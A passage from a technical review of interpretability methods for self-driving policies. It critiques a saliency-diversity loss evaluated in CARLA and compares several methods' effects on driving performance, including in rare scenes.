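The first factor turns each map into shares that add up to 1, and the second reduces the weight of weakly active maps. The loss is the negative sum of the largest share at each location. Suppose two equally active maps cover four locations. If both have the shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the largest shares add up to 1 and the loss is −1. If the second map's peak moves to another location, the largest shares add up to 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.6 and the loss falls to −1.6.

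Training applies this loss to the features of the trajectory branch and to those of the control branch, both for the current step and averaged over four future steps. The loss adds no delay when the car drives. However, it falls when maps cover different places, regardless of what is there, so two maps could also lower it by highlighting different patches of sky.

To measure interpretability, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn compare the set $S$ of highlighted pixels with the set $G$ of pixels inside boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights:

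$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}, \qquad \text{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|} .$$

Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the boxes that the map highlights, and saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the highlighted area that lies in boxes. Missed and surplus pixels both lower intersection over union (IoU). Across four CARLA towns, the new loss raised GTC from 0.06–0.09 to 0.27–0.33, but IoU and SC stayed at 0.01–0.02.

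This pattern suggests that the maps simply highlight more of the image. Suppose the boxes contain 1,000 pixels. A map that highlights 4,500 pixels, 90 of them in boxes, has a GTC of 0.09 and an SC of 0.02. If it highlights 15,000 pixels, 300 of them in boxes, GTC rises to 0.30 while SC and overlap (IoU) stay at 0.02. A map that highlighted the whole image would have a perfect GTC. In the same towns, IoU with the road surface rose from at most 0.02 to at least 0.30, so the highlighted area spread to much of the road. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn reply that things outside the boxes also matter for driving. This is true of the road, but it means that GTC can't show a sharper focus on pedestrians or vehicles.

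The maps also come from the last layer of the image encoder, so they don't show what the planning layers use. To link the maps to the output, the researchers correlated the amount of saliency with the steering commands from TCP's two branches. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.19 with the new loss, and −0.22 and −0.06 without it. They take the positive signs as evidence that the policy attends to relevant cues. But steering runs from −1 to 1, so unless they used its absolute value, a positive sign means saliency is higher when the car steers to one particular side.

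The driving results are more encouraging. The table compares TCP with and without the new loss on LAV, a public set of CARLA routes, and on the leaderboard's secret routes. Infractions are per kilometre.

| Measure | LAV: TCP | LAV: with loss | Leaderboard: TCP | Leaderboard: with loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 53.1 | 61.9 | 58.6 | 70.7 |
| Route completed | 88.4% | 98.4% | 83.1% | 95.6% |
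| Infraction penalty (1 is best) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Vehicle collisions | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Red lights run | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Stop signs run | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Leaving the road | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Running out of time | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Getting stuck | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

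Most of the gain in driving score comes from completing more of the route. The new version ran more stop signs than TCP on the LAV routes, and on the leaderboard it hit more vehicles and left the road more often. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute the extra stop-sign violations to speed. CARLA counts a stop if the car slows to 2 m/s in the right area, and TCP, which drove more slowly, did this more often by accident.

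The LAV result is weak evidence because Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also used these routes to choose the weight of the new loss. They tried six weights, with driving scores from 42.9 to 60.4, and four of the six scored below plain TCP. The scores don't rise or fall steadily with the weight, so much of the spread may be chance variation between training runs.

The leaderboard result is better evidence because nobody could tune the policy on the secret routes. But each version has only one result, and the 12-point gain is smaller than the 21-point spread between the scores that different teams reported for TCP. At the chosen weight, the loss probably doesn't make driving worse and may improve it. Even if driving improves, more varied features could help the planner without making its decisions easier to understand.

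### The methods compared

| Method | Change to the policy | Measured cost or gain | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, edited scenes, probes, SAEs used only to read activations | None | No change in driving | Certain, since the policy stays the same |
| SAE inserted into the policy | A reconstruction replaces the activations | EPDMS 0.524 before, 0.497 with the chosen SAE, 0.418 to 0.552 with others of the same type | Weak: one policy with an unusually low starting score |
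| Readable scene as a side branch | Extra training tasks | *TransFuser*: EPDMS up from 82.6 to 83.6; PARA-Drive: fewer collisions with motion and occupancy tasks | Moderate, but the size of the gain varies widely |
| Plan computed from one readable output | The planner loses its internal features | Collision rate up from 0.14–0.38% to 0.97–1.85% | Moderate: same policy, but an open-loop test |
| Concept layer (CW-Net) | New final layers | Progress and collision-free rate within half a percentage point | Moderate: closed loop, but the planner receives objects |
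| Written reasons | New training data and output | Alpamayo-R1: error down from 0.994 to 0.868 m on difficult scenes, 70 ms for writing; no gain in Song and colleagues' model | Mixed, mostly from open-loop tests |
| 19-neuron controller | Small network replaces the controller | Open-loop error comparable to larger networks | Weak beyond lane keeping |
| Decision trees | Tree replaces the network | From 4% below to 3% above the best network | Moderate for simple tasks, none for camera input |
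| Diversity loss | Extra training loss | Driving score up from 58.6 to 70.7 | Weak to moderate: one leaderboard result per version |

The figures in the table come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Driving performance dropped most clearly when the planner's only input was a single readable output. Most other methods either still give the planner access to internal activations or were tested on tasks simple enough to need only a few inputs.

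### No loss on average

Most of these figures are averages, which can hide a large loss in rare scenes. CW-Net's lane-following test had 968 scenes. Suppose ten of them contained a cyclist, and the original planner hit the cyclist in one while CW-Net did so in six. The collision-free rate would fall by only half a percentage point, which would appear as almost no loss in the table above.

A loss in driving performance is most likely where the readable part of the policy leaves something out. CW-Net's eight-concept version has no score for cyclists, and a tree whose formulas each use two inputs ignores all other inputs when it evaluates a formula. Designers tend to keep the concepts and inputs that matter in common scenes, so the average driving score will look good even if the policy has lost information it needs only occasionally.

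Readable policies can also perform better in rare scenes. The 19-neuron controller handled disturbances that the LSTM could not, and written reasons improved Alpamayo-R1's driving more in difficult scenes than in ordinary ones.

To measure the difference, researchers would have to collect the rare scenes deliberately and report results on them separately. Detecting a rise in the rate of collisions with cyclists from 10% to 20% takes about 200 cyclist scenes per version, by the formula used earlier for comparing two policies. If one lane-following scene in a hundred contains a cyclist, researchers would need a random sample of about 20,000 scenes to include 200 with cyclists.
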